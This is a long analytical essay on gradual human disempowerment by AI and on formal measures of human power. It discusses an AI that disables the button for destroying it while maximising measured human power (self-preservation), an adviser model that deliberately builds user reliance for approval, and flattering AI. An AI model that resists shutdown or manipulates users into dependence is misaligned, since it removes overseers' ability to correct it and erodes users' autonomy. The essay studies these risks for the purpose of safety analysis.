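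*Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* points out that the leading theories are about where a government's revenue comes from, and criticises earlier studies for relying on poor data, so better data might help. The source of revenue will matter for AI too, since two countries with equally large AI industries could finance their governments very differently.

### Owning the machines

People whose work loses its value may still own property. The AI researcher Tom Davidson relies on this in a critique of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve either misaligned AI (AI that does not do what people want) or power concentrated in a few people. A third version, in which AI is well aligned and everyone still loses influence, seems coherent to him but perhaps ten times less likely.

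The economic argument is that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of their computing power, because AI workers are easy to copy. That would leave them little to save, and governments could tax whatever remained. Owners would not need to understand the new economy, because they could have AI invest for them.

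Davidson accepts that this protects owners rather than people in general, and expects wealth to become very concentrated. AI advisers would not change that. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that if everyone had equally good advisers, everyone would earn the same return, and the present inequality of wealth would become permanent. Even this is optimistic for small savers, because at a 10% return, someone with $10,000 makes only $1,000 a year and would have to sell their investments to live, unless living costs fell dramatically. Someone with $10 billion makes $1 billion a year and can reinvest nearly all of it.

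In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge doubts that even large owners of capital would keep control. The example is the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power but lost its dominance within one or two centuries. Millidge gives five reasons.

- The most valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories and railways.
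- Landowners could not simply buy a share of everything, because much of the growth was in new firms that often needed little outside money.
- They could not charge newcomers the full value of what they supplied, because they did not know how much a factory would earn on a given site.
- Fast growth turned these small losses into large ones.
- Investors had less control over a business than the people who ran it.

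A simple calculation illustrates the fourth reason. If existing owners lose 1% of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of growth, they still have about 37% of their original share after a hundred rounds. If they lose half of their share each round, which is closer to what Millidge thinks happens, they have less than 1% of the original after seven rounds.

Readers disputed the history. Some pointed out that the heirs of the European nobility are still rich on average. TLIO's *The UK's 50 biggest landowners revealed* repeats, second-hand, a magazine's figure that the aristocracy still owns a third of Britain. Others replied that this counts only the survivors, since the French royal family and the Qing dynasty lost their position. Nobles also made up about 2% of Europe's population in the eighteenth century, probably a far larger share than live on land rents now. Nobody in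 the debate had figures on what became of the typical landowner. Both sides could be right, because a family can keep its fortune while its class loses control of the country. Millidge expects something similar for humanity, with people living in great comfort but holding a shrinking share of power.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the industrialists who displaced the aristocracy were working for themselves. One commenter imagines aristocrats who had the same share of all industrialists and workers as they had of capital, with every one of those people devoted to making them richer. Those aristocrats would probably have kept their position. Well-aligned AI would work for its owners in the same way and keep none of the gains for itself. Millidge's argument is therefore strongest for AI systems that keep some of what they earn, either because they pursue their own goals or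 because the law lets them own property.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a kind of company that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. The company could hold property and sign contracts. An owner who disliked what the AI was doing would have real leverage, because they could take the assets as dividends and close the company. But an owner of a profitable company might prefer to let the AI use some of the assets for its own goals, as a sort of salary, which would be a leak of the kind Millidge describes. To protect everyone else, Arbel and colleagues rely on taxes, redistribution and votes. They assume that governments would still respond to voters, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

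### Who can invest, and who protects the investment

In a reply to Davidson, one of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, even with an AI adviser. The co-author thought this was mostly an unintended result of consumer protection laws. A company may sell shares to the public later, but early investors may already have taken much of the gain. Another commenter answered that such restrictions apply to AI systems at least as much as to people, so they do not explain why AI would end up with the wealth. Davidson concluded that the restrictions would concentrate wealth among the people legally allowed to invest. The restrictions therefore support the prediction of a small, powerful elite more than the prediction that all humans lose out.

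Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson objected that this is already true. The co-author answered that wages limit the damage, since a worker whose savings disappear can still earn a living, but a pensioner whose pension disappears might starve. This is a strong answer. People without wages would have much more to lose from confiscation, even though their lack of wages does not make it any more likely.

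Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would have an income that did not depend on a yearly vote for redistribution. It would still depend on the state to protect their investments, and on someone having enough influence to get the scheme adopted.

### AI representatives

Davidson also suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. It could read every draft law, notice when a new rule would hurt its user, and contact the AI representatives of other people with the same problem. This contact might matter most, because groups that can replace each other lose their leverage when they undercut each other, and AI representatives could make it much easier for them to bargain together.

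But a representative can only use the leverage its user already has. A tenants' lawyer is useful because tenants have legal rights and pay rent they can withhold. An AI speaking for people with nothing to withhold could do little more than ask. Their votes would help only as long as someone carried out the result.

People would also have to want an honest representative. Trying to build the best case against this view, Davidson imagines companies selling AI that flatters its users, because users prefer it and because honest AI makes the companies look bad. The few people who insisted on honest AI might keep their share of the world's wealth, but if that share was below 1%, they would still lose every vote. Davidson finds this scenario more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and so might also be truthful where they can't.

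### Leaders who lead in name only

The people who run the leading states and AI companies presumably have the best chance of keeping their leverage. Davidson finds it hard to see how they could lose it if their AI were well aligned. There are only a few dozen of them, they would have truthful advisers to warn them, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

Kulveit replies that large institutions don't work this way. Their leaders often serve the institution more than it serves them, and its AI systems would follow the institution's interests too. If a government's AI systems were loyal to the state in general, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems were loyal to the president personally, the country would be moving towards a dictatorship, and citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asks why leaders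 would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

Kulveit's main example is the British monarchy. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from offices that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say in what those offices collected and could spend the money. The present king has almost no say, though taxes are still collected in his name. Human owners could likewise receive income in name only, while AI systems decided what to do with it.

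A critic objects that kings gave up power because of violence or fear of it. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and opponents drove out James II and installed a king who accepted new limits. The French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave way peacefully, but they knew what had happened to the others. On this reading, the closest AI equivalent would be violent takeovers in some countries followed by surrender elsewhere, which is the more familiar kind of AI catastrophe. The critic allows that persuasion also played a part. The best writers were mostly commoners, and their arguments for giving power to the people persuaded some aristocrats.

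The British case supports Kulveit's claim that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but not the claim that they lose that power without a struggle, because Parliament had its own leverage and used it. Davidson shows that human owners and leaders would start with large advantages, but assumes that they would have honest AI, listen to it and manage to cooperate. Another of Kulveit's co-authors thinks leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power after which their AI takes over.

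Some of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit thinks people could still lose their influence to AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those goals tolerably well. Davidson thinks that with AI that good, gradual disempowerment would be much less of a worry than AI seeking power. Neither has evidence to settle this, since nobody has run a state or a large company with such systems. But they disagree mainly about whether the people at the top would keep their leverage. Davidson accepts that most other people could lose theirs.

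## If people's needs were met, would losing influence still be a loss?

Suppose a country's AI-driven institutions keep everyone healthy, rich and content. People choose their own homes, friends and hobbies, but no vote, strike or complaint can change what any institution does. If the institutions decided to flood a valley for a reservoir, they would give the residents better houses elsewhere, but the residents could not stop the flooding.

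A hedonist would find nothing missing from these lives, as long as the people really felt content. But as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains, hedonists also have to accept that a person's life would go better if they plugged into the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a lifetime of pleasant experiences that only seem real. Most people recoil from plugging in, mainly because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them.

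On a desire account, the answer depends on what people want. Someone who wanted to save the valley has lost something, even if they now live in a nicer house, while someone who never cared about public decisions may have lost nothing. On an objective-list account, the answer depends on what is on the list. The classic items that the Happier Lives Institute gives include success but not influence. Some kinds of success require influence, though, so a campaigner in this country can't succeed, while a gardener can.

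The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed looking at people's capabilities. *The capability approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025) defines these as the things people can do or be if they choose, such as being well nourished or travelling, and defines functionings as the capabilities people have realised. Sen's usual example compares someone who is starving with someone who is fasting. Both go hungry, but only the person fasting could eat. The people in the imaginary country have excellent functionings and plenty of private capabilities, but they cannot take part in public decisions. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum included political participation in a list of central capabilities. Sen preferred to leave the list to public debate. The people in the imaginary country could hold that debate, but they could never act on it.

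### Influence as protection

Influence is valuable largely as a means to other things. The people in the example depend entirely on their institutions continuing to look after them. If a software update, a new owner or an energy shortage changed that, they could do nothing about it. Influence protects all of a person's other interests at once, so it is valuable even to people who would hate taking part in government.

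Influence also lets people correct mistakes, including those of institutions designed to help them. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, considers fixing an AI's motives permanently so that it could never turn against people. This would remove one danger but increase the risk that the machine's idea of people's interests could come to differ from their own. An institution built in 1950 to serve people's interests as experts then understood them might still be treating homosexuality as an illness.

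*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines the related argument that people should have a say in how AI systems behave because they know best what is good for them. That argument is less convincing if the AI has detailed information about them. A system with access to someone's medical records and messages might predict better than that person which job would make them happy. But the prediction would not settle how much happiness should matter compared with, say, living near their parents.

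Nobody knows how to make certain that institutions will always serve people well, so people have a strong practical reason to keep influence over those institutions. The thought experiment assumes this certainty, which removes the practical reason and leaves the question of whether influence matters for its own sake.

### Self-government

Suppose a woman of forty lets her parents choose her job, home and husband because they have always overruled her, and she ends up happier than she would have been with her own choices. Many people would still think something had gone wrong, because her life, though pleasant, is not one she chose. A population that lives under excellent laws it had no part in making is in a similar position.

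Superior knowledge doesn't obviously answer this complaint. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that someone has a right to give orders because they know best. A surgeon knows far more about an operation than the patient does, but still needs the patient's consent. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies Estlund's work to AI.

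Intuitions about such cases are weak evidence, though, because it is hard to imagine a real guarantee of good treatment. Readers who feel sorry for the woman may be picturing her parents choosing badly. Some of the apparent value of self-government is therefore probably the protection it gives against bad treatment.

### The kindly master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains why power over people might be bad even if nobody misuses it. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traces the idea to ancient Rome and the image of a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he likes, but only because his master lets him.

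In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent dominates another's choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving someone about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could fire staff for talking about politics dominates them at election time, even if the employer lets everyone speak. Pettit defines freedom as *non-domination*, the absence of such power.

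This definition is narrower than it may seem. Strangers who might one day band together against someone do not dominate that person now, because they have not yet formed a group that could act. Pettit is also mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. People have enough security in these if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

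People can live under domination without knowing it, so their contentment does not disprove it. The dominating agent can be a group, even one that only carries out ready-made plans. Pettit's example is a team of lifeguards, who would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. An AI-driven ministry that followed set rules might dominate citizens in the same way. But Pettit also requires the agent to be aware of its power, and it is unclear what would count as awareness in a ministry run by software.

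Sparrow applies this account to an AI that is far more capable than people and benevolent towards them. On this view, power is compatible with freedom only if people can contest its use and, in the last resort, overthrow whoever holds it. People could not overthrow an AI that could outwit every attempt, so even if it treated them well, they would be in the position of a pet with a kind owner.

The power may belong to whoever designed the system. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment* gives the example of a self-driving car that will not go above a certain speed. If this coerces the driver, the main coercer is the person or organisation that set the limit.

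Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks the more serious complaint is about inferiority to other people. On his view, only human beings can be someone's superior in this sense, so AI systems that ruled everyone equally would make nobody inferior, but a small group that ruled through AI could make everyone else inferior. Kolodny accepts that rule by an alien power may also be objectionable, but thinks this is less clear. Pettit thinks sharing the loss equally would not remedy it.

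### Wanting only what one can get

IEET's *Freedom*, an essay from an institute for technology ethics, recounts Pettit's argument that freedom is more than getting what one wants. Otherwise, a prisoner could become free by learning to want whatever the warden allows. Philosophers call such wants *adaptive preferences*. Sen raised a similar problem for measures of welfare, because people who have been poor for a long time may learn to expect little and say they are satisfied.

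In the imaginary country, the grandchildren of the people from the flooded valley might never think of protesting. A survey would find that nobody wanted a say. The institutions would then score perfectly on Kulveit and colleagues' definition of alignment, which depends only on whether people get what they want.

Yet people often adapt sensibly. A runner who loses a leg and takes up chess has found a new source of enjoyment, and plenty of people who could vote find politics dull. It helps to ask whether people would keep the preference if they had other options, and whether those who benefit from it helped produce it. If the institutions had also decided what the grandchildren learned about protest, the grandchildren's lack of interest would be poor evidence that they had lost nothing.

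*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, a prisoner who wants only what the warden was going to allow anyway does not have control.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three losses. *Domination* is illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to build a good daily life, including the ability to get food and shelter and form social connections. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales defines these terms for AI systems that seize power, but they are also useful when the loss is gradual.

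Power over people does not always disempower them. An honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but has the players' consent and uses the power to help them. A wealthy AI that hired people for its own purposes is a harder case. Some philosophers would call this domination unless the AI used its power in order to benefit the workers, while others would be satisfied if the workers benefited at all. Bales leans towards the stricter view. Either way, domination could occur without the other two, because the workers might have good daily lives and an AI with limited goals would have little reason to direct civilisation.

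AI systems could incapacitate people without ever giving them orders, by taking so much land and energy that people could no longer live well. People could also be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Bales imagines people flourishing and governing themselves on Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, in which people have no say.

Whether the people on Earth would be free in Pettit's sense depends on why the AI systems left them alone. If people had weapons that could deter an attack, they would have leverage. If they had only the AI systems' goodwill, they would be like the slave with the kindly master, though their daily lives might look the same in either case.

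The comfortable population with the flooded valley is disenfranchised and, by Pettit's standard, dominated, though it is not incapacitated. However, Bales defines disenfranchisement in terms of humanity as a whole. By this definition, humanity would still be shaping civilisation if one human dictator controlled everything through AI, even though almost everyone would have as little say as under AI rule.

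### Would well-aligned AI govern better?

People often govern badly. They favour their own group, put off difficult problems and start avoidable wars. AI systems that served people's interests might be better informed, fairer and more patient, and might give people more of what they want than people could get for themselves. In that case, refusing to hand over decisions could be a terrible mistake.

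People could hand over work to AI without giving up all their influence. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that aligned AI systems could represent people in lawmaking when people lack the capacity to take part themselves. The law might then match their interests better than when representatives guess at those interests between elections. The paper is more cautious about replacing human participation completely.

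*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) goes further and argues that some domination might be acceptable. Luck describes two futures in which a decadent humanity plans to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, even though its AI dominates people. Luck also points out that parents have power over their children that the children cannot control, and that the children would lose good care without it. People should therefore want as much freedom as possible, but not so much that nobody could stop them from doing something terrible.

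This is a good argument against treating non-domination as the only thing that matters, but it does not show that domination is harmless. It also assumes that the AI would interfere only when it should, and Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would do this. Children also grow up, whereas people might never outgrow their dependence on a much more capable AI.

People would also have difficulty knowing whether the AI is governing well. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't need to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. Rost argues that it is doubtful they could do so when the authority is vastly more capable than they are. The safeguards that limit a central bank, such as accountability and the power to revoke its mandate, can partly compensate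 for one another's failures. With a far more capable AI, they would begin to fail together because they all depend on people's ability to oversee it.

The best reply is therefore to let AI make many decisions while people keep a real ability to take them back. This would preserve most of the benefits if the AI governed well and limit the damage if it didn't. Voters might still dismiss an excellent AI for raising an unpopular but necessary tax. It is uncertain how much harm such mistakes would do, but losing the ability to correct a bad AI could be far worse.

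### Most people have little influence now

A voter in a national election has almost no chance of deciding the result, and billions of people live under governments they cannot vote out. Chin and colleagues mention an argument that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. A farmer under a corrupt dictator might get better roads and hospitals from AI-run ministries, and it is hard to say what influence she would have given up. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a loss of democratic control.

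But a group can have a lot of influence even if each member has very little. One train driver on strike is a nuisance, but all of them together can stop the railway. Even people under a dictator have had some of this leverage. Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative to who has it and at what level. The farmer has almost no control over national policy and a good deal over her farm, and she also shares in whatever influence farmers have together. AI could remove that shared influence without changing anything she does alone.

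The objection shows that people who already have little influence would lose less than others. It doesn't show that having little influence is good, or that people should stop seeking more. Any measure of the loss needs to start from how much influence each group actually has today, which may be much less than its formal rights suggest.

### Why favour human preferences?

Preference utilitarians think the best outcome is the one that most satisfies preferences, and that equal preferences count equally no matter who has them. If AI systems have preferences that matter morally, running on silicon is no reason to discount them. Their gain in influence could then outweigh people's loss. Few people today regret the aristocracy's loss of power, because so many others gained from it. Parents also accept that their children will become independent and pursue their own goals.

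The argument assumes that AI systems have preferences that matter morally, which nobody has established. Software that reliably increases a company's profits might have no more interests of its own than a thermostat does. The aristocracy's decline improved the lives of commoners, but gradual disempowerment could shift influence to firms and ministries whose growth benefits no one, human or AI.

Even if AI systems do have such preferences, it matters whether those systems exist yet. Bales allows that once AI systems with moral status outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have more influence, but adds that this would not make it desirable to create them. AI systems are easy to copy, so a company could make a billion copies that all wanted the company to grow, and their preferences might then outweigh everyone else's. Some preference utilitarians avoid this result by not counting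 it as a benefit to create a preference and then satisfy it. But on their view, people have no reason to create such AI systems for the systems' own sake.

The objection does show that being human is not enough to justify a permanent monopoly on influence. But a preference utilitarian must still count people's preferences, including any preference for governing themselves.

### What a measure has to record

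The theories differ on why influence matters, but all of them support recording it alongside welfare. Even a hedonist should want to know if people are losing the means to protect their happiness. Influence and welfare need separate figures, because an index that averaged them could rise while a comfortable population grew richer and lost its last effective vote.

Satisfaction surveys are not enough to measure welfare, because people may have adapted to having few options, so it helps to record their options too. Similarly, a record of what people did is not enough to measure their influence. The staff who could lose their jobs for talking about politics may still talk about it every day, so measuring influence also requires working out what would happen if they and their employer wanted different things. One formal measure of power builds on the idea of capabilities to do this.

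Anyone reporting either figure has to state whom it describes. An average for humanity could hide the fact that a small group had nearly all the influence, or that some group's needs were unmet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents effective human influence as a number between 0 and 1, but doesn't specify how that influence is divided among people. The paper also distinguishes having little influence now from having little chance of ever regaining it. Two populations with the same low score could therefore have very different prospects if only one could still replace its institutions. If AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, the groups in the record will have to include them.

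## How can one person's power be measured?

Measuring a person's influence means comparing what happens when they act with what would have happened otherwise. The political scientist Robert Dahl built a definition of power on this comparison in 1957. As Oberman (2026) recounts in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Dahl held that one party has power over another to the extent that it can change what the other does. Two probabilities turn this into a number:

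power = Pr(outcome if the person acts) − Pr(outcome if they do not)

Suppose a ministry wants to flood a valley for a reservoir. The probability that it goes ahead is 80% if nobody objects and 50% if a certain resident does. The resident's power over the decision is 30 percentage points. A neighbour who wants the reservoir will probably get it, but if her letters of support don't change the probability, her power over the decision is zero, even though the ministry serves her interests.

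This calculation covers one act and one outcome, but the resident could also sue, move away or stand for election, and cares about more than the valley. Later researchers have tried to sum up everything a person could do or want in a single figure.

### Empowerment

The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure called *empowerment* in 2005, as a possible guide for animals and robots that have no particular task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the most information that an agent's actions could send through the world to its own senses:

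empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the action, S′ is what the agent perceives later, and I is their mutual information, the amount by which seeing S′ reduces uncertainty about which action the agent took. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, so the result depends on what someone could do, not on what they actually do.

Empowerment is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A light switch that always works gives its user 1 bit, and a dead switch gives none. If one press in ten does the opposite of what the user wants, the switch gives about 0.53 bits. When each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the person can tell apart, so eight results give 3 bits.

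In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use a corkscrew to explain the idea's appeal. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no wine to open, because it adds to what they could do. Klyubin and colleagues give money in the bank and a chimpanzee's rank in its group as other examples of things that provide more options.

This definition of empowerment counts only influence that people can perceive. If a citizen of an AI-driven state complained and the complaint changed a ministry's rules, but the citizen never found out, it would add nothing to their empowerment, although it would count as power on Dahl's definition. Empowerment also depends on the period over which it is measured, so a vote that takes four years to change anything adds nothing to empowerment measured over a month.

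A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't include goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has three turns and might have any of four goals, and an assistant can set up the controls in two ways.

In the first case, the person has seven working switches that don't affect the goals, and every goal is out of reach. The person can flip one switch or none on each of three turns, which gives 8 options per turn, 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. In the second case, the switches don't work, but the person can reach whichever goal they like. They can reach one of four goals on one of the three turns, or reach none, which gives only 13 possible histories and about 3.7 bits of empowerment. An assistant that maximised empowerment would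 choose the first case, even though the switches there are useless. Someone who can change every colour on a government website but cannot appeal against a decision is in much the same position as the person with those switches.

### POWER

Alexander Turner and colleagues brought goals into the calculation with a measure called POWER, which they used to study whether AI systems would tend to seek power. It relies on reward functions. A reward function R gives each state of the world a number for how good that state is for someone with a particular set of wishes. POWER is the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best result a person could achieve from their present state s. Apart from a normalisation,

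POWER(s) = E[V*(s, R)]

where V*(s, R) is the value of the best plan for R, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions.

For example, suppose each outcome is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. A person who can bring about only one outcome gets 0.5 on average. With two outcomes to choose from, the better one is worth 0.67 on average, and with eight, the best is worth 0.89.

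Oberman's first objection is that someone has to choose the distribution of reward functions, and critics think the results of theorems about power-seeking depend heavily on that choice. The second is that POWER mixes influence with luck. In a country whose institutions ensure that everything is worth between 0.9 and 1 to everybody, a resident with no choice at all would score 0.95, more than the person with eight options.

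That is a serious fault in a measure of influence, because people would score highly as long as institutions looked after them, even if nothing they did made a difference. Subtracting what each person would get without choosing, in the spirit of Dahl's comparison, would lower the resident's score to 0 and the other person's to about 0.39.

### The chance of attaining each goal

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want AI systems to protect and increase human power, and they base their measure of it on Sen's idea of capabilities. They treat a goal as the set of states in which someone has attained it, such as all the states in which the valley is dry. For each goal g, they estimate a capability C(g), the probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. A person's power is then

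I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum is over all the goals on a list. The exponent ζ (zeta) has to be greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2.

Suppose the goals are to live in one of eight towns. If the person could move to any of them for certain, the sum would be 8 × 1² = 8, and their power would be 3 bits. If a housing office approved only half of all requests, each capability would be 0.5, the sum would be 8 × 0.5² = 2, and their power would be 1 bit. The uncertain approvals would reduce their power as much as losing six of the eight towns and keeping a certain choice between the other two.

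If the office ignored the request and picked a town at random, each capability would be one eighth and the result would be −3 bits. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 partly because of this symmetry between full control and pure chance. Their full version also counts at least one goal that the person has already attained, which keeps the result from falling below zero. These examples leave that goal out.

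The measure doesn't depend on what people actually want, so it would still show a lack of influence among people who had learned not to want any.

However, the goals have to be mutually exclusive. Suppose the list had eight compatible goals, such as being fed, housed, healthy and entertained, and institutions supplied all eight whatever the person did. Every capability would be 1, and the person would have 3 bits of power without any influence. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an earlier version of the measure that avoids this by making every possible course of events fulfil exactly one goal. If institutions decided everything, one goal would then be certain and the others impossible, so the person would have 0 bits.

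### Adding people together

If one person has 5 bits of power and another has 1, their average is the same as if both had 3. To make inequality visible, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual figures as follows:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

This sum is over people. The parameter ξ (xi) can be any positive number, and higher values give more weight to whoever has the least power. The 2025 version suggests a value of at least 1. With ξ = 1, if two people have 3 bits each, the sum is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4 and P is 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the sum is 1/32 + 1/2 = 17/32 and P is about 0.91.

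This aversion to inequality is strong. As long as the second person stays at 1 bit, P remains below 1 however powerful the first becomes. With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each and one loses it, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. With ξ = 3, even unlimited gains to seven others could not make up for it. Heitzig and Potham accept that this may look extreme, and defend it on the grounds that everybody has some minimal rights. This aversion is a moral choice, so anyone who publishes P should also publish the individual figures and the value of ξ.

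P also falls when the population grows. Adding a third person with 3 bits would lower P from 2 to about 1.4, even though nobody had lost anything. P therefore cannot be used to compare a large country with a small one, or a country with itself a century earlier.

P also excludes power that people have only as a group, as striking train drivers do. Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could calculate a group's capability to attain shared goals, and political scientists have separate measures of voting power in formal votes.

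Heitzig and Potham designed P as part of an objective for AI systems, but a system pursuing it may remove some human control. In one of their models, a person can do more with an AI system's help than without it, and the system can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most of the cases they examined, a system that maximised long-term human power would disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It would usually leave the pause button working. An institution built this way could take away people's ability to abolish it while their measured power rose. This is a reason to use such measures to monitor institutions and to be careful about giving them to institutions as goals.

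### What a person can guarantee

Someone with many attainable goals might still depend on the goodwill of whoever helps them attain those goals. Oberman studies this problem with a model of an adviser that can only send messages. The person is free to ignore every message but in practice follows the advice a fraction ε of the time. This reliance grows with use:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly a message builds it. A flattering message might have a higher η than a plain answer. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, reliance rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.185, and eventually levels off at two thirds. Oberman gives the example of a driver who checks an assistant's directions at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later cannot work out the route alone.

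Oberman measures the person's power by what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

W = max min V

V is how well things go for the person, judged by some set of wishes. The minimum is over the adviser's possible messages and the maximum is over the person's plans, so W is the result that the best plan guarantees against the worst advice. The person has one guarantee for each set of wishes they might have, and their power is the collection of all these guarantees. Oberman presents this as a mathematical version of Pettit's idea of freedom, because an adviser that could do harm lowers the guarantee by the same amount whether it is kind or unkind.

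In Oberman's simplest example, a person chooses each day between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without advice, they would always choose the hard one. If they follow advice 40% of the time and the adviser always recommends the easy task, they do the hard one on 60% of days, so they can guarantee an average of 0.6.

The *disempowerment index* is a separate figure. It is the difference between what the person could have achieved without the adviser, starting from the beginning, and what they can now expect, given how the adviser actually behaves. It has three parts:

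index = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for good advice

Displacement is the harm from the situation past advice has put the person in, such as having given up a career. The lost guarantee is how much worse the person could do from now on if the adviser gave the worst possible advice. The credit is for any advice better than that.

In the daily example, nothing carries over from one day to the next, so displacement is zero. With reliance at 0.4, an adviser that recommends the easy task produces an index of 0.4 a day. If it recommends the hard task instead, the credit cancels the lost guarantee and the index is 0, but the person can still guarantee only 0.6. The index therefore measures how well things are going for the person, and a regulator who looked only at it would miss the loss of influence, which the guarantee measures.

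Oberman also shows why an adviser might build up reliance on purpose. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, and users who rely on it more approve of it more. In each round, it can either give the most helpful answer or send a message that builds reliance but earns 0.1 less approval. This message closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance. If the user starts with no reliance, that adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. The adviser values approval in each round 5% less than in the round before.

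In a session of fifteen rounds, a reliance-building message in the first round can raise approval in the fourteen later rounds. The extra approval is worth about 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 the adviser loses by sending the message, so the adviser just answers. In a session of sixteen rounds, the extra approval is worth about 0.102, and the adviser starts to build reliance.

The effect at sixteen rounds is tiny because the adviser cultivates only once and reliance reaches just 1%. Oberman's formula implies that if the sessions never ended, the adviser would cultivate for 64 rounds, until reliance reached about 47%. The user could then guarantee only about 53% of what they could achieve alone.

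These numbers are illustrative, and the model rests on the strong assumptions that reliance grows at the same rate whether the advice is good or bad, and that people never use advice to make a better plan of their own. We would need evidence from real users to know how much they come to rely on AI systems.

The model gives good reason not to rely on a single check at launch, because the adviser's own messages change the quantity that the check measured. A cap on reliance that the conversation cannot change would limit how much of the guarantee is lost. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough that each session starts without the reliance built up in the last would remove its incentive to cultivate reliance. Neither measure would undo the effects of past advice.

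### What each measure needs to know

The measures differ in the information they require and in the score they would give to someone who is well served by institutions but has no say in them.

| Measure | What its user must know or choose | Score of a well-served person with no say |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl's difference | The probability of an outcome with and without the person's act | Zero |
| Empowerment | The perceptible effects of every action, and a time horizon | Zero |
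| POWER | The effects of every action, and a distribution of reward functions | Can be high |
| Heitzig and Potham's I | The effects of actions, a list of goals, and how the person would pursue each | Zero if the goals are alternatives, but can be high otherwise |
| Oberman's guarantee | The person's unaided abilities, their reliance, and the worst advice they could get | Low if the help could turn into harm |
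| Oberman's index | The same, and how the adviser actually behaves | Can be zero, meaning no loss |

The choice of measure matters even in simple worlds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds, each with fifty situations, and ranked the situations by empowerment and by a figure that increases with Heitzig and Potham's measure. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order. Every outcome in these worlds counted as a goal, which made agreement easier.

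#### The choice of goals

Whoever writes the list of goals can change the result. If the eight goals included "eat an ice cream" and an official split it into a hundred flavours, the list would have 107 entries, and the measured power of a person who could attain them all would rise from 3 bits to 6.7. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

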